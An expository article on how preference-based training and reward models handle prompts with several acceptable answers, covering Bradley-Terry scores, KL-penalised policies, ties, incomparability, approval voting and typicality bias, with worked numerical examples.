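# Training and evaluating AI against sets of acceptable answers

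## What does it mean for a task to have many acceptable answers?

The prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, including red and green, and countless wrong ones, such as brown. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) uses this prompt to test the scoring models that help train chatbots. It is a useful example because hardly anyone would dispute which answers are right.

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text. People or programs then judge their answers, both to train them further and to compare the finished models. In much of this judging, a rater picks the better of two answers, or an answer key lists one correct answer and everything else counts as wrong. These methods work for "What is the capital of France?" but not as well for the rainbow prompt, where what matters is whether an answer belongs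 to the acceptable set, meaning all the answers or actions that would do for the task. A ranking orders answers from best to worst, with or without ties, but doesn't show which ones are acceptable. For example, knowing that a rater preferred "red" to "green" doesn't tell us whether "green" is acceptable.

The standard for an acceptable answer varies with the task. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) ties it to correctness for factual questions, to values or social norms for normative questions, and to the rules of the domain for tasks such as proofs. The number of acceptable answers varies too. The usual list of colors has seven entries, the infinitude of primes has at least 200 known proofs, and the number of possible poems about AI is unlimited. Nobody can list every acceptable poem, but a reader can still judge whether a given poem is acceptable.

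### Four reasons for more than one answer

If a person asks for any color of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are interchangeable answers. Two programs that pass all of a programmer's tests can also be interchangeable, but that depends on the purpose. If one runs much more slowly than the other, they aren't interchangeable for a user with a slow computer. A rater comparing two interchangeable answers should record a tie, which means that neither is better, whether both are good or both are bad.

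Acceptable answers can be good in different ways. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, includes two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. One is in tidy couplets with a moral about finding joy in a small world, and the other plays on the fish's three-second memory. A reader may be unable to say which is better and still not think them equally good. To check, suppose someone repairs one weak line in the couplets. If the poems had been exactly equal, the repaired version would now be better, yet many readers would hesitate just as before. Such answers are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. If a rating form has only a single "tie" box, raters can't record whether two answers are incomparable or equally good.

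A task can have several acceptable answers because more than one is correct, or because only one is correct and there is too little information to identify it. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a patient who has a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. The clinician suspects appendicitis or a kidney stone. Both diagnoses are reasonable to propose, though the clinician is looking for the single true one. The clinician might then order a blood count and a urinalysis, and both tests are appropriate. Better information can narrow the diagnoses to one, but it will not show that ordering either test was a mistake.

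Whoever builds a test has to decide whether to accept plausible but false answers, and two of the datasets that Puri and colleagues use differ on this. In DDXPlus, a collection of medical cases, the target is the list of conditions that are plausible given the patient's symptoms and history, so every condition on the list counts as correct, even if the patient doesn't have it. The other dataset adapts HotPotQA, a set of questions that each come with ten paragraphs of text, two of them relevant. Puri and colleagues removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs but kept the original answer key, so a well-founded guess counts as correct only if it happens to be true.

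The last reason is ambiguous wording, in either the request or the criterion for grading it. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has the answer Tbilisi if the user means the country and Atlanta if the user means the American state. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, define an ambiguous question as one with valid answers that cannot all hold under a single interpretation. "How should I organize my desk?" has many answers but is not ambiguous, because the answers are compatible. So are "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe" as answers to where the Colosseum is. The rainbow prompt is not ambiguous either, since red and green are both colors of the rainbow. The distinction is easy to get wrong. In an existing collection of questions, Lee and colleagues found 206 that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous but that had only one reading.

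Conflict between candidate answers is not quite enough to diagnose ambiguity, however. "Appendicitis" and "kidney stone" are rival answers too, and there the clinician's question has only one meaning. What differs is the remedy. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) draws the line by what is missing: an ambiguous request leaves open which problem the user means, while an underspecified one poses its problem clearly and omits facts needed to solve it. A double meaning is at least visible in the request. A missing fact leaves no trace there, and a model can quietly assume a value for it and answer with confidence. (Usage varies. Kirsten and colleagues apply "underspecified" to any prompt that leaves out an important constraint, including "Recommend me a good book".)

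Vagueness is a further problem, which *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes as clear meaning with fuzzy boundaries. For example, the seven colors of the rainbow divide a continuous spectrum by convention, so a strict grader would reject "turquoise" as a color of the rainbow and a lenient one would accept it.

Grading instructions often suffer from both faults. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of raters who must decide whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American rater may answer no, taking the word as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may answer yes, taking it as a slur from the Second World War. Guerdan and colleagues would accept every response that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation, so here they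 would accept both. That seems right as a description of the item, but accepting both answers to a yes-or-no question rules nothing out, so the item can no longer be used to distinguish a good model from a bad one.

### One member or the whole set

"Red" is an acceptable answer to "Name a color of the rainbow", since any one color will do, but it fails as an answer to "List the colors of the rainbow", which requires all of them. Ordinary questions differ in the same way. An answer to "Who came to the party?" should normally name every guest, while one café is enough for "Where can I get coffee near here?" Kirsten and colleagues give "List the Nobel Prize winners from 2025" as a request where the user wants every member of a bounded set.

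It helps to count complete replies rather than single colors. If order does not matter, a request for one color has 7 acceptable replies, a request for three different colors has 35 (the number of ways to choose three from seven), and a request for all seven has one. A task that requires the whole set therefore has a single right answer, and an ordinary answer key can grade it if the key is complete. Many practical requests fall between requiring one item and requiring all of them. For example, a doctor reading a list of possible diagnoses wants it to include the serious ones but doesn't need the far-fetched ones.

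What we should require of a model can also depend on whether we consider one user or many. A student who asks for a famous physicist needs only one, and Einstein is a good reply. Kirsten and colleagues sampled replies to a prompt of this kind 100 times and found that models named only about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia page, with Einstein the most frequent. Each student still gets a good answer, but thousands of students keep getting the same few names, and someone responsible for the service may care about that even when no individual user does.

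### How judgments become training

Developers usually turn judgments into training data by collecting preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another language model has marked as preferred. Developers use a large number of these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score that stands in for human judgment. The reward model is often a language model modified to output a single number instead of text.

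The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the scores to the pairs. If answer 1 has score r1 and answer 2 has score r2, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 is

p = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 0.5 probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices recorded in the data as probable as possible. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities.

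The next step is to train the chatbot itself against these scores. The model being trained is usually called the policy, and it can be treated here as a probability distribution over answers. Asked for a color of the rainbow, a poor policy might answer "red" 50% of the time, "green" 30% and "brown" 20%. Reinforcement learning samples answers from the policy, scores them, and shifts probability toward the answers that scored well.

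Since the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, a policy trained hard enough against it will start to exploit its mistakes. Developers therefore hold on to the reference model, which is the model as it was before preference training, and charge the policy for moving away from it. This charge is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute the divergence, one takes the logarithm of the new probability of an answer divided by its old probability, and averages this over the answers that the policy now gives. A setting called beta fixes the price. If the poor policy above is the reference model and training turns it into one that always says "green", the divergence is ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2, and the penalty is 1.2 times beta. Training then aims for the highest value of

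average reward − beta × divergence from the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution. For each answer y with reward r(y), the best policy gives

probability of y = (reference probability of y) × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words: start from how likely the answer was before, multiply by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and rescale. Suppose that "red" and "green" each earn a reward of 1, "brown" earns 0, and beta is 0.5. The factor for the two correct colors is e², about 7.4, and the factor for brown is 1. After rescaling, "red" stands at about 60%, "green" at 36% and "brown" at 3%. With beta at 2 the penalty is four times as heavy, and "brown" keeps 13%. In both cases "red" remains five-thirds as likely as "green", exactly as in the reference model, because equal rewards multiply both by the same factor.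 Habits that the model had before training thus carry over among answers with equal scores. When scores differ, a small beta magnifies the difference.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective using preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It trains the policy to raise the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference model, more than the rejected answer's.

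Some tasks can be scored without a model of human preferences. A verifiable reward is a 1 or 0 from an automatic check, such as whether a number matches the known solution or a program passes its tests. Recent training recipes combine verifiable rewards with reward models. Lambert describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek finished training its R1 model with verifiable rewards on reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences. An automatic check can handle the rainbow prompt very well if its answer key includes all seven colors. If the key contains only "red", then "green" earns the same 0 as "brown", so the check scores a correct answer as wrong.

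### Alternatives to a single winner

The simplest change is to let raters record ties, as comparison forms with the options win, tie and lose already do. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) go further in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* and let a rater mark every option that seems reasonable. Ordinal bands sort answers into a few ordered grades, such as unacceptable, acceptable and good, without ranking answers within a grade. A model can also output a set of answers, like a clinician's list of possible diagnoses, and earn credit for each correct one. Abstention means declining to answer or admitting to not knowing, and *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of when models hold back, also counts asking for clarification when a request is unclear. Satisficing objectives seek a good enough outcome by setting a cutoff score above which an answer is acceptable and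 giving no further reward for exceeding it.

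## What does a ranking leave out about which answers are acceptable?

A ranking doesn't show where the cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable answers lies. Suppose a rater ranks five answers, a to e, from best to worst, with no ties. If the cutoff is below e, all five are acceptable, and if it is above a, none are. It could also be in any of the four gaps between neighbors, so the ranking is consistent with six different sets of acceptable answers. WhyDoMath's *Approval Voting and Its Use in Professional Societies* shows the same six cutoff positions for a voter who ranks five candidates.

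Suppose we know that answers a, b and c are acceptable and that d and e are not, but we don't know the ranking. If every acceptable answer ranks above every unacceptable one, a, b and c can be ordered in six ways and d and e in two, which makes 12 possible rankings. The five answers form ten pairs. We know which answer ranks higher in the six pairs that contain one acceptable and one unacceptable answer, but not in the other four.

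A ranking doesn't determine which answers are acceptable, or the reverse. Brams and Sanver (2006) make this point about elections in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*. They write a voter's full judgment as a ranking with a bar between the acceptable and unacceptable candidates, such as a b c | d e. Five answers have 120 strict rankings and 32 possible acceptable sets, but 720 rankings with a bar.

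A ranking doesn't show which answers are acceptable, so even the top answer may be wrong. A rater asked to rank "pink", "brown", "gray", "black" and "Tuesday" as colors of the rainbow might put "pink" first, as a pale red, and "Tuesday" last, but none of the five is acceptable. Similarly, when a rater prefers one of two answers, both may be acceptable, or neither, or only the preferred one. The preference rules out only the case where the rejected answer is acceptable and the preferred one isn't.

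The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that a preference compares two items, while "good" evaluates one, so a ranking alone doesn't show which answers are acceptable. Philosophers who tried to define "good" in terms of "better" had to add something. In 1966 Chisholm and Sosa added neutral states of affairs, and called a thing good if it was better than one of these. Bargaining has a natural neutral point, since negotiators can rank only the outcomes they would rather have than no deal. For a chatbot, the neutral point might be giving no reply. If a rater includes "no reply" in the ranking as a sixth item, its place marks a cutoff. (Six items have 720 orders, the same number as five items with a cutoff.) But this may be the wrong cutoff, since a rough translation of a medicine label can be better than no translation and still not be fit to print.

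### Neither better nor equal

Bradley-Terry scores give each answer a number, but only the differences between scores carry information, so a score of 3 doesn't mean "acceptable". Each pair compares answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't put scores for different prompts on a common scale, and a cutoff that works for poems may not work for tax questions. Developers can fix this by collecting some direct judgments of acceptability.

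A cutoff won't help with incomparable answers. As Chang (2005) points out in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another, so a single score has to rank any two answers or make them equal. The small-improvement argument is meant to show that some pairs are neither ranked nor equal. The repaired couplets in the previous section were an example of this argument. A standard example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a person who could succeed either as a lawyer (career A) or as a clarinettist (career B).

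1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+, the same legal career with slightly better pay, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ would then be better than B, which contradicts step 3. So A and B are not equally good.

The argument is older than Raz's example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, by Andersson and Hsieh, traces a version about preferences to the 1950s. (Philosophers often call such options "incommensurable" and use "incomparable" more strictly. Here "incomparable" keeps the broader sense given earlier.)

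"Better" in these steps means better in some stated respect. Chang (2013) notes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that two careers may be incomparable for well-being and comparable for economic security. Similarly, graders may find it easy to rank two poems for meter even if nobody can rank them overall, but that ranking does not measure overall quality.

One reply is that A and B have a ranking that we don't know. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, and A is at 70, A+ at 71 and B at 73, but the rater can tell only that B is somewhere between 60 and 80. The rater can't tell whether B is better than A, or whether it is better than A+. The rater hesitates just as in Raz's example, but the three options have a complete ranking. So hesitation alone doesn't establish steps 1 and 3, which require that neither option is better, not just that nobody can tell which is.

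This reply seems strong for diagnoses but much weaker for poems, because it depends on there being something left to find out. A test may reveal whether a patient has appendicitis or a kidney stone. *Preferences* calls a gap of this kind uniquely resolvable, and contrasts it with gaps that people could fill in several ways and gaps that nobody can fill. No such test exists for a reader who has already read both goldfish poems several times. Someone could still insist that there is a hidden fact about which poem is better, but then it's fair to ask what that fact would consist of.

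Another reply is that "better", like "bald", may have borderline cases, where it is neither true nor false that A is better than B. Incomparability requires it to be false. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, contends that the argument gives no way to distinguish vagueness from incomparability, and philosophers still disagree about which explanation is right. The dispute matters little to someone collecting judgments, because more evidence or better raters can remove ignorance but not vagueness or incomparability. On any of these accounts, a rater who hesitates as much over A+ and B as over A and B has no grounds for recording A and B as exactly equal.

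Ruth Chang accepts the argument but thinks it shows something less drastic than a failure of comparison. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) proposes "on a par" as a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their fields differ too much for them to be exactly equal, yet comparing them makes sense. To show that they are comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang holds that one small step up the series can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart.

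The weak point is the premise about small steps. Someone who dislikes sugar can't taste one extra grain in a cup of coffee, but 999 extra grains make the coffee clearly worse. Small steps that seem harmless one at a time can add up, and the options may similarly stop being comparable somewhere along the series. Much of the interest in parity comes from the further belief that a choice between options is justified only if they can be compared. People who don't share that belief have less need for a fourth relation.

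One way to represent this relation with numbers, which Chang discusses and doubts, is to give each item a range instead of a single number, and to call one item better only if its whole range lies above the other's. This works for A, A+ and B if B has a wide range that overlaps both of the others. It fails if we add B+, which is better than B but not better than A. For A+ to be better than A, its range must begin above the top of A's. Since A+ isn't better than B, the top of B's range must be at least as high as the bottom of A+'s, and therefore higher than the top of A's. The same reasoning, starting from B+ and B, puts the top of A's range higher than the top of B's, and both can't be true.

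Giving each answer two scores works better. Suppose the couplets score 7 for craft and 4 for wit, while the joke about the fish's memory scores 4 for craft and 7 for wit. One poem counts as better only if it is ahead on one score and not behind on the other. Raising the couplets to 8 for craft makes them better than they were, but still not better than the joke, and the same is true in reverse if the joke rises to 8 for wit. Averaging the two scores would lose this result, because the original poems would tie at 5.5 and either improvement would break the tie.

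### Choosing without a best answer

A person can still choose between two answers when they are incomparable and neither is best. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes an optimal alternative, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other alternative beats. Suppose that x and y are both better than z but are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. Then x and y are maximal, nothing is optimal, and a person can sensibly choose x or y but not z. When every pair is either ranked or equal, and the ranking is consistent, the maximal alternatives are also optimal.

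In Sen's own example, terrorists threaten to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people somewhere else, and only one of the two can be prevented. Sen argues that someone could reason about this as fully as possible and still not rank the two losses, even though the same person easily judges the destruction of all Syria to be worse than the destruction of Nineveh. The incomplete ranking is then a conclusion of the person's reasoning, not a sign that they stopped thinking too soon.

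Maximality also helps people who haven't finished thinking or can't get the facts. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen observes that we may have to choose even if our judgment is incomplete. The donkey in the old story starves between two haystacks because it can't tell which is better. One probably is better, but eating from either would be better than starving. So someone who only has to choose can often do so without settling whether the options are incomparable or they just don't know which is better.

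The maximal answers can differ from the acceptable ones, though. Among the couplets, the repaired couplets and the joke, only the last two are maximal, because the repaired couplets beat the originals, but all three poems might be acceptable. (Choosing the original couplets because they are good enough would be satisficing, which Sen's rule doesn't permit.) And if the only candidates for a color of the rainbow are "brown" and "gray", at least one is maximal but neither is acceptable. Like a ranking, maximality relies only on comparisons, so it can't supply a cutoff for acceptability.

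### Counting first choices and counting approvals

When many people judge the same answers, the method of counting their judgments can hide an answer that nearly all of them accept. Suppose 100 readers compare four summaries of a news story: a brief one, a detailed one, a humorous one and a plain one.

| Readers | First choice | Second choice | Summaries they accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | brief | plain | brief, plain |
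| 30 | detailed | plain | detailed, plain |
| 15 | humorous | plain | humorous, plain |
| 10 | humorous | plain | humorous |
| 10 | plain | brief | plain |

If each reader names only a favorite, the brief summary wins with 35 votes, though 65 readers don't accept it, and the plain summary comes last with 10. In approval voting, people mark every option they accept, and the option with the most marks wins. The plain summary would then come first with 90 marks, against 35, 30 and 25 for the others.

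Part of the problem is counting only first choices. Readers' second choices are enough to show that the plain summary would beat the brief one by 65 to 35 in a two-way vote, and the other two by larger margins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* credits Borda, in the eighteenth century, with noticing that a count of first choices can elect an option that would lose a two-way vote against every rival. Full rankings avoid that mistake, but they still don't show how many people accept the winner. Suppose every reader in the table keeps the same ranking but accepts only their first choice. The plain summary still wins every two-way vote, but only 10 readers in 100 now accept it.

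Something similar probably happened in New York's 1970 election for the US Senate. The conservative James Buckley won with 39% of the vote, while two more liberal candidates, Ottinger and Goodell, took 37% and 24%. *Approval Voting* (Brams and Fishburn, 1978) reports an estimate that under approval voting Goodell, who came third, would have won with about 59%, against about 55% for each of the others. The reasoning is that supporters of both rivals would have accepted Goodell as well. The estimate reconstructs ballots that nobody cast, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

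Brams and Fishburn also prove a result for elections in which each voter sorts the candidates into a better group and a worse group and doesn't care about differences within either. In these elections, approval voting always elects a candidate whom no rival would beat in a two-way majority vote, and it is the only single-ballot method without rankings that guarantees this. Similarly, if the answers in the acceptable set are interchangeable and the unacceptable ones are equally useless, approvals leave nothing out.

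People usually care about differences among the answers they accept and among those they reject, but approvals don't record how strongly they feel. Suppose 100 people rate two summaries from 0 to 10 and accept anything rated 5 or higher. Sixty people give the first summary a 10, and the other 40 give it a 4. Ninety people give the second summary a 6, and the other 10 give it a 4. The second summary wins on approvals by 90 to 60, although the first has the higher average rating, 7.6 against 5.8. Rankings don't record strength of feeling either, since a narrow second place looks the same as a distant one. Ratings do record it, if we assume that one person's 10 means the same as another's.

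Which summary to publish depends on what the 40 critics mean by "unacceptable". If they find the first summary slightly dull, their objection shouldn't outweigh the enthusiasm of the other 60, but if they can't understand it, the approval count is the better guide.

### The case for ranking

An acceptable set treats the answer that just passes like the one that people love. Brams and Sanver give an example with nine voters and four candidates:

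- Four voters: a b c | d
- Three voters: b c | a d
- Two voters: d a c | b

All nine voters accept candidate c, but c is nobody's first choice, and six of the nine prefer a. Brams and Sanver worry that a candidate like c may win approval by being bland, as a "lowest common denominator". They propose first keeping only the candidates that a majority accepts, here a, b and c, and then using the rankings to choose among them. Candidate a wins because a majority prefers it to each of the other two, but three voters then get a candidate they don't accept. That may be reasonable for an office that only one person can hold, but it is harder to defend for a chatbot, which could give different users different answers.

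Cutoffs can also be arbitrary. Electowiki's *Approval voting* has an example with 15 voters whose rankings never change. Six rank the candidates A, B, C, five rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, B, A. If everyone approves only their favorite, A wins with 6 votes. If the last four voters also approve their second choice, B wins with 9. If instead the middle five do so, C wins with 9. The voters can be honest in all three cases, and the result depends entirely on how strict each group is. Supporters of approval voting reply that the cutoffs contain real information that the rankings omit. That is a good reply if the voters share a standard, such as whether a program passes its tests. If each rater instead judges what is "acceptable" by how they feel at the time, the approvals mostly measure how strict the raters are.

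Rankings suffer less from this problem because graders can disagree about the cutoff and still agree on the order. A strict and a lenient grader might disagree about whether "turquoise" is a color of the rainbow, but both could rank it below "green" and above "brown". However, ranking a long list is hard work. Twenty answers need 20 yes-or-no judgments, while ranking them involves 190 possible pairs, though a careful rater can skip many of these.

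A complete ranking also keeps a series of replacements from making a draft worse. Suppose an editor replaces a draft with any new version that isn't worse. The editor may switch from the repaired couplets to the joke, since neither poem is better, then from the joke to the original couplets for the same reason, and end up with a worse poem than at the start. Andersson and Hsieh describe the same problem for someone who moves back and forth between law and music, accepting a slightly worse career each time. The editor couldn't end up with a worse draft this way if every pair of drafts were either ranked or exactly equal and the ranking were consistent.

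Philosophers have proposed ways to avoid this problem while keeping incomparability. John Broome suggests that someone who turns down the better legal career for music has also turned down any worse legal career, and should stick to that decision. Similarly, the editor can keep the old drafts and compare each new version with all of them, not only the latest. This works, but it requires remembering earlier options, which a ranking makes unnecessary.

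A verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" often doesn't show a learner how to improve. If a beginner's attempts succeed 1% of the time, the chance that all eight attempts in a batch fail is 0.99^8, or about 92%. Every attempt in such a batch gets the same verdict, so the beginner can't tell which came closest. Ranking the attempts would show this, even though none of them is acceptable yet. An expert whose attempts nearly all pass also gets the same verdict on most of them, but a ranking can still point toward a faster program or a funnier poem. For the rainbow prompt, however, an acceptable answer can't be improved, so a teacher who keeps ranking "red" above "green" is only teaching a personal taste.

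## What happens when training must pick a winner among acceptable answers?

Suppose three raters must each say whether "red" or "green" is the better answer to "Name a color of the rainbow". They have no reason to favor either, so each picks at random. Three votes can't split evenly, so one answer always wins, and a quarter of the time all three raters agree by chance. If the developer records only the winning answer and the losing one, the preference pair looks just like one in which "red" beat a wrong answer such as "brown".

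### From a small lead to near-certainty

Now suppose that many raters compare the two colors and 60% choose "red". Bradley-Terry scores reproduce this split if they differ by ln(0.6/0.4), which is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. That is a fair record of a mild preference. The trouble starts when the developer trains the policy against these scores. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / beta), so it multiplies the ratio between two answers by

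exp(gap / beta) = (odds that a rater prefers the first answer)^(1 / beta).

With a gap of ln 1.5 and beta at 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5^10, or about 58, so two answers that began equally likely end at about 58 to 1. If two raters in three prefer "red", the odds are 2 to 1 and the multiplier is 2^10, or 1,024. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula for the ideal policy under DPO.

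The table shows how many times the ideal policy outputs "red" for each time it outputs "green", if the two were equally likely before training. The values of beta come from experiments. Chen and colleagues used 0.7 for translation from Chinese and 0.1 for summaries, and Malik and colleagues used 0.05 for reinforcement learning.

| Raters who prefer "red" | Beta = 0.7 | Beta = 0.1 | Beta = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
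| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 55% | 1.3 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 58 | 3,325 |
| Two in three | 2.7 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Real training usually stops short of the ideal policy, and developers sometimes rescale the scores, so a real chatbot may end up far from these figures. Still, the direction of the effect is clear. With beta at 1, the policy would output "red" and "green" in the proportions in which raters chose them, and any smaller beta exaggerates the majority's view.

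Keeping only majority verdicts further exaggerates the preference for the more popular answer. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing "red", a panel of three picks "red" about 65% of the time. Scores fitted to many such verdicts reproduce the 65%, and at beta = 0.1 the ratio of "red" to the other answer rises from 58 to about 450.

The starting probabilities also affect the result. The poor policy described earlier answered "red" 50% of the time and "green" 30%. If 60% of raters prefer "red", training raises the ratio of "red" to "green" from 5:3 to about 96:1. If 60% prefer "green", then "green" becomes about 35 times as likely as "red".

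Chen and colleagues point out that when raters split evenly between two answers, the starting ratio between those answers doesn't change. So forcing a choice between equally good answers would do little harm if every pair had many raters and they chose at random.

### Random choices and consistent tie-breakers

Developers usually have many pairs of answers but few raters for each pair. A reward model computes scores from features that recur across prompts, such as length or tone, rather than storing a separate score for every answer. Random choices on different prompts therefore partly cancel out.

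Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of equally good answers, each to a different prompt, and one answer in each pair is longer. If the raters choose at random, the longer answer wins about 5,000 times, give or take 50. Fifty extra wins would justify a reward gap of only 0.02 in favor of longer answers, which at beta = 0.1 makes the longer answer about 1.2 times as likely as the shorter one.

But raters who can't find a real difference may still favor the longer, more polished or more familiar answer. If they choose the longer answer 60% of the time, the gap is 0.41 and the ratio is again 58 to 1, now on every prompt where length varies, including prompts no rater saw. Collecting more pairs only measures this habit more precisely. The label doesn't record why a rater chose an answer, so the reward model learns the tie-breaker as part of quality.

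Even when winners are chosen at random, the effects of those choices cancel only partly. A feature that appears in three pairs can look good or bad by luck. A large reward model can also memorize individual pairs, especially if it trains on the data more than once. Malik and colleagues note that developers usually make a single pass for this reason, though eight of their eighteen best reward models made two passes.

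Some developers throw out the close calls. Chen and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3, whose developers discarded pairs with similar responses before DPO. This removes many coin flips but not necessarily the tie-breakers. If the better answer in the remaining pairs is usually also the longer one, the model can still learn to favor length, and it will apply that lesson to answers of equal quality. (Developers could instead keep the close calls and label them as ties, which the next section takes up.)

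### The better of two bad answers

Suppose raters see only two answers to the rainbow prompt, "gray" and "brown", and 60% choose "gray" as the less wrong. Bradley-Terry scores of 3.41 and 3 fit this split just as well as scores of −6.59 and −7, because only the difference between scores matters. A score of zero therefore doesn't mark the boundary between right and wrong answers.

The missing zero point also affects the policy, because subtracting 10 from every score doesn't change the ideal policy. With beta at 0.1, "gray" therefore becomes 58 times as likely as "brown" if the two started out equally likely, just as "red" did against "green". A developer who checks only whether the policy now favors the preferred answer will count this as a success.

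The comparison can still be useful, because the less bad of two essays may well show a model how to improve. But training can also make a model confident in an answer that nobody would accept. If the raters had also compared "red" with "gray", nearly all of them would have chosen "red", and both wrong colors would have scored far below it. So the problem is worst where all the candidates are bad, as they often are on hard prompts.

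Some ways of collecting pairs make this more likely. In the method Chen and colleagues describe for Qwen2, the model being trained writes several responses to a prompt, and a reward model selects the best and worst as a preference pair. If all the responses are wrong, one of them still becomes the preferred answer unless the developers filter it out at another step.

Common tests of reward models can miss the problem. In five of the six parts of RewardBench 2, the benchmark that includes the rainbow prompt, a reward model chooses among four answers of which exactly one is right, so these parts don't test whether it can detect when all four are wrong.

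### How reward models score equally good answers

The sixth part of RewardBench 2, called Ties, has 102 prompts with several right answers each. Malik and colleagues wrote them by hand with some help from AI models. A reward model scores each answer. Its result on the benchmark depends both on whether every right answer scores above every wrong one and on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

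For example, suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.8, "violet" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0. The right answers all score above the wrong one, the gap is 1.6 and the spread is 0.4, so the model passes both checks. If "violet" scored only 1.2, it would still be above "brown", but the gap would shrink to 0.2 and the spread would grow to 1.8. Training against those scores would do more to replace "violet" with "red" than to replace "brown" with "violet".

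The 21 leading models of 2025 that Malik and colleagues list scored from 67.2 to 90.6 out of 100 on Ties. The model with the best overall average scored only 81.2, so a reward model that is good at finding the one right answer isn't always the best at treating several right answers alike.

Even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee variety, because the check compares the spread with the gap, while the policy depends on the absolute size of the spread. In the passing example, "red" leads "violet" by just 0.4, but at beta = 0.1 that makes "red" about 55 times as likely if the two started out equally likely.

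Developers may also have little reason to look at Ties. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on tests of math, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, Ties scores predicted the results less well than scores on most other parts of the benchmark, because those tests don't measure what Ties measures. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the other five parts but not for Ties. It defines the task of an AI judge, a language model that rates other models' outputs, as selecting the best response. That format probably explains the omission, since a judge that must pick one color can't show that it considers all seven equally good.

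For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of answers to open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They gathered 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs. Scores from language models, reward models and AI judges correlated substantially less with the average human ratings among answers that people rated about equally good, and among answers on which people disagreed.

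Part of this fall is unavoidable. If people rate ten metaphors almost equally, the small remaining differences are largely luck, which no judge can predict. The result would be more worrying if reward models also gave such answers widely different scores. Jiang and colleagues say that current reward models do this, but a lower correlation doesn't establish it, because correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, not how spread out the scores in either set are.

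### A preference for familiar text

The best-studied tie-breaker is familiarity. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias and connect it to older findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have met before and to believe what is easy to read. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict text, gives to it. In their theory, the reward that raters' choices reveal is

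reward = true quality + alpha × ln(reference probability),

where alpha is the strength of the bias and the base model serves as the reference model. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy makes the probability of an answer proportional to

(reference probability)^(1 + alpha / beta) × exp(true quality / beta).

Among answers of equal quality, only the first factor differs. With no bias, the exponent is 1 and the answers keep their original proportions. With alpha at 0.5 and beta at 0.1, the exponent is 6 and the ratio of "red" to "green" grows from 5:3 to about 21:1. In this case, the tie-breaker always favors whatever the model was already likely to write.

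To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer usually got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated alpha at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when it was unusually typical relative to its rival than when it was unusually untypical.

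Equally correct answers can differ in quality, however. A base model will often assign a lower probability to a rambling answer than to a clear one, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

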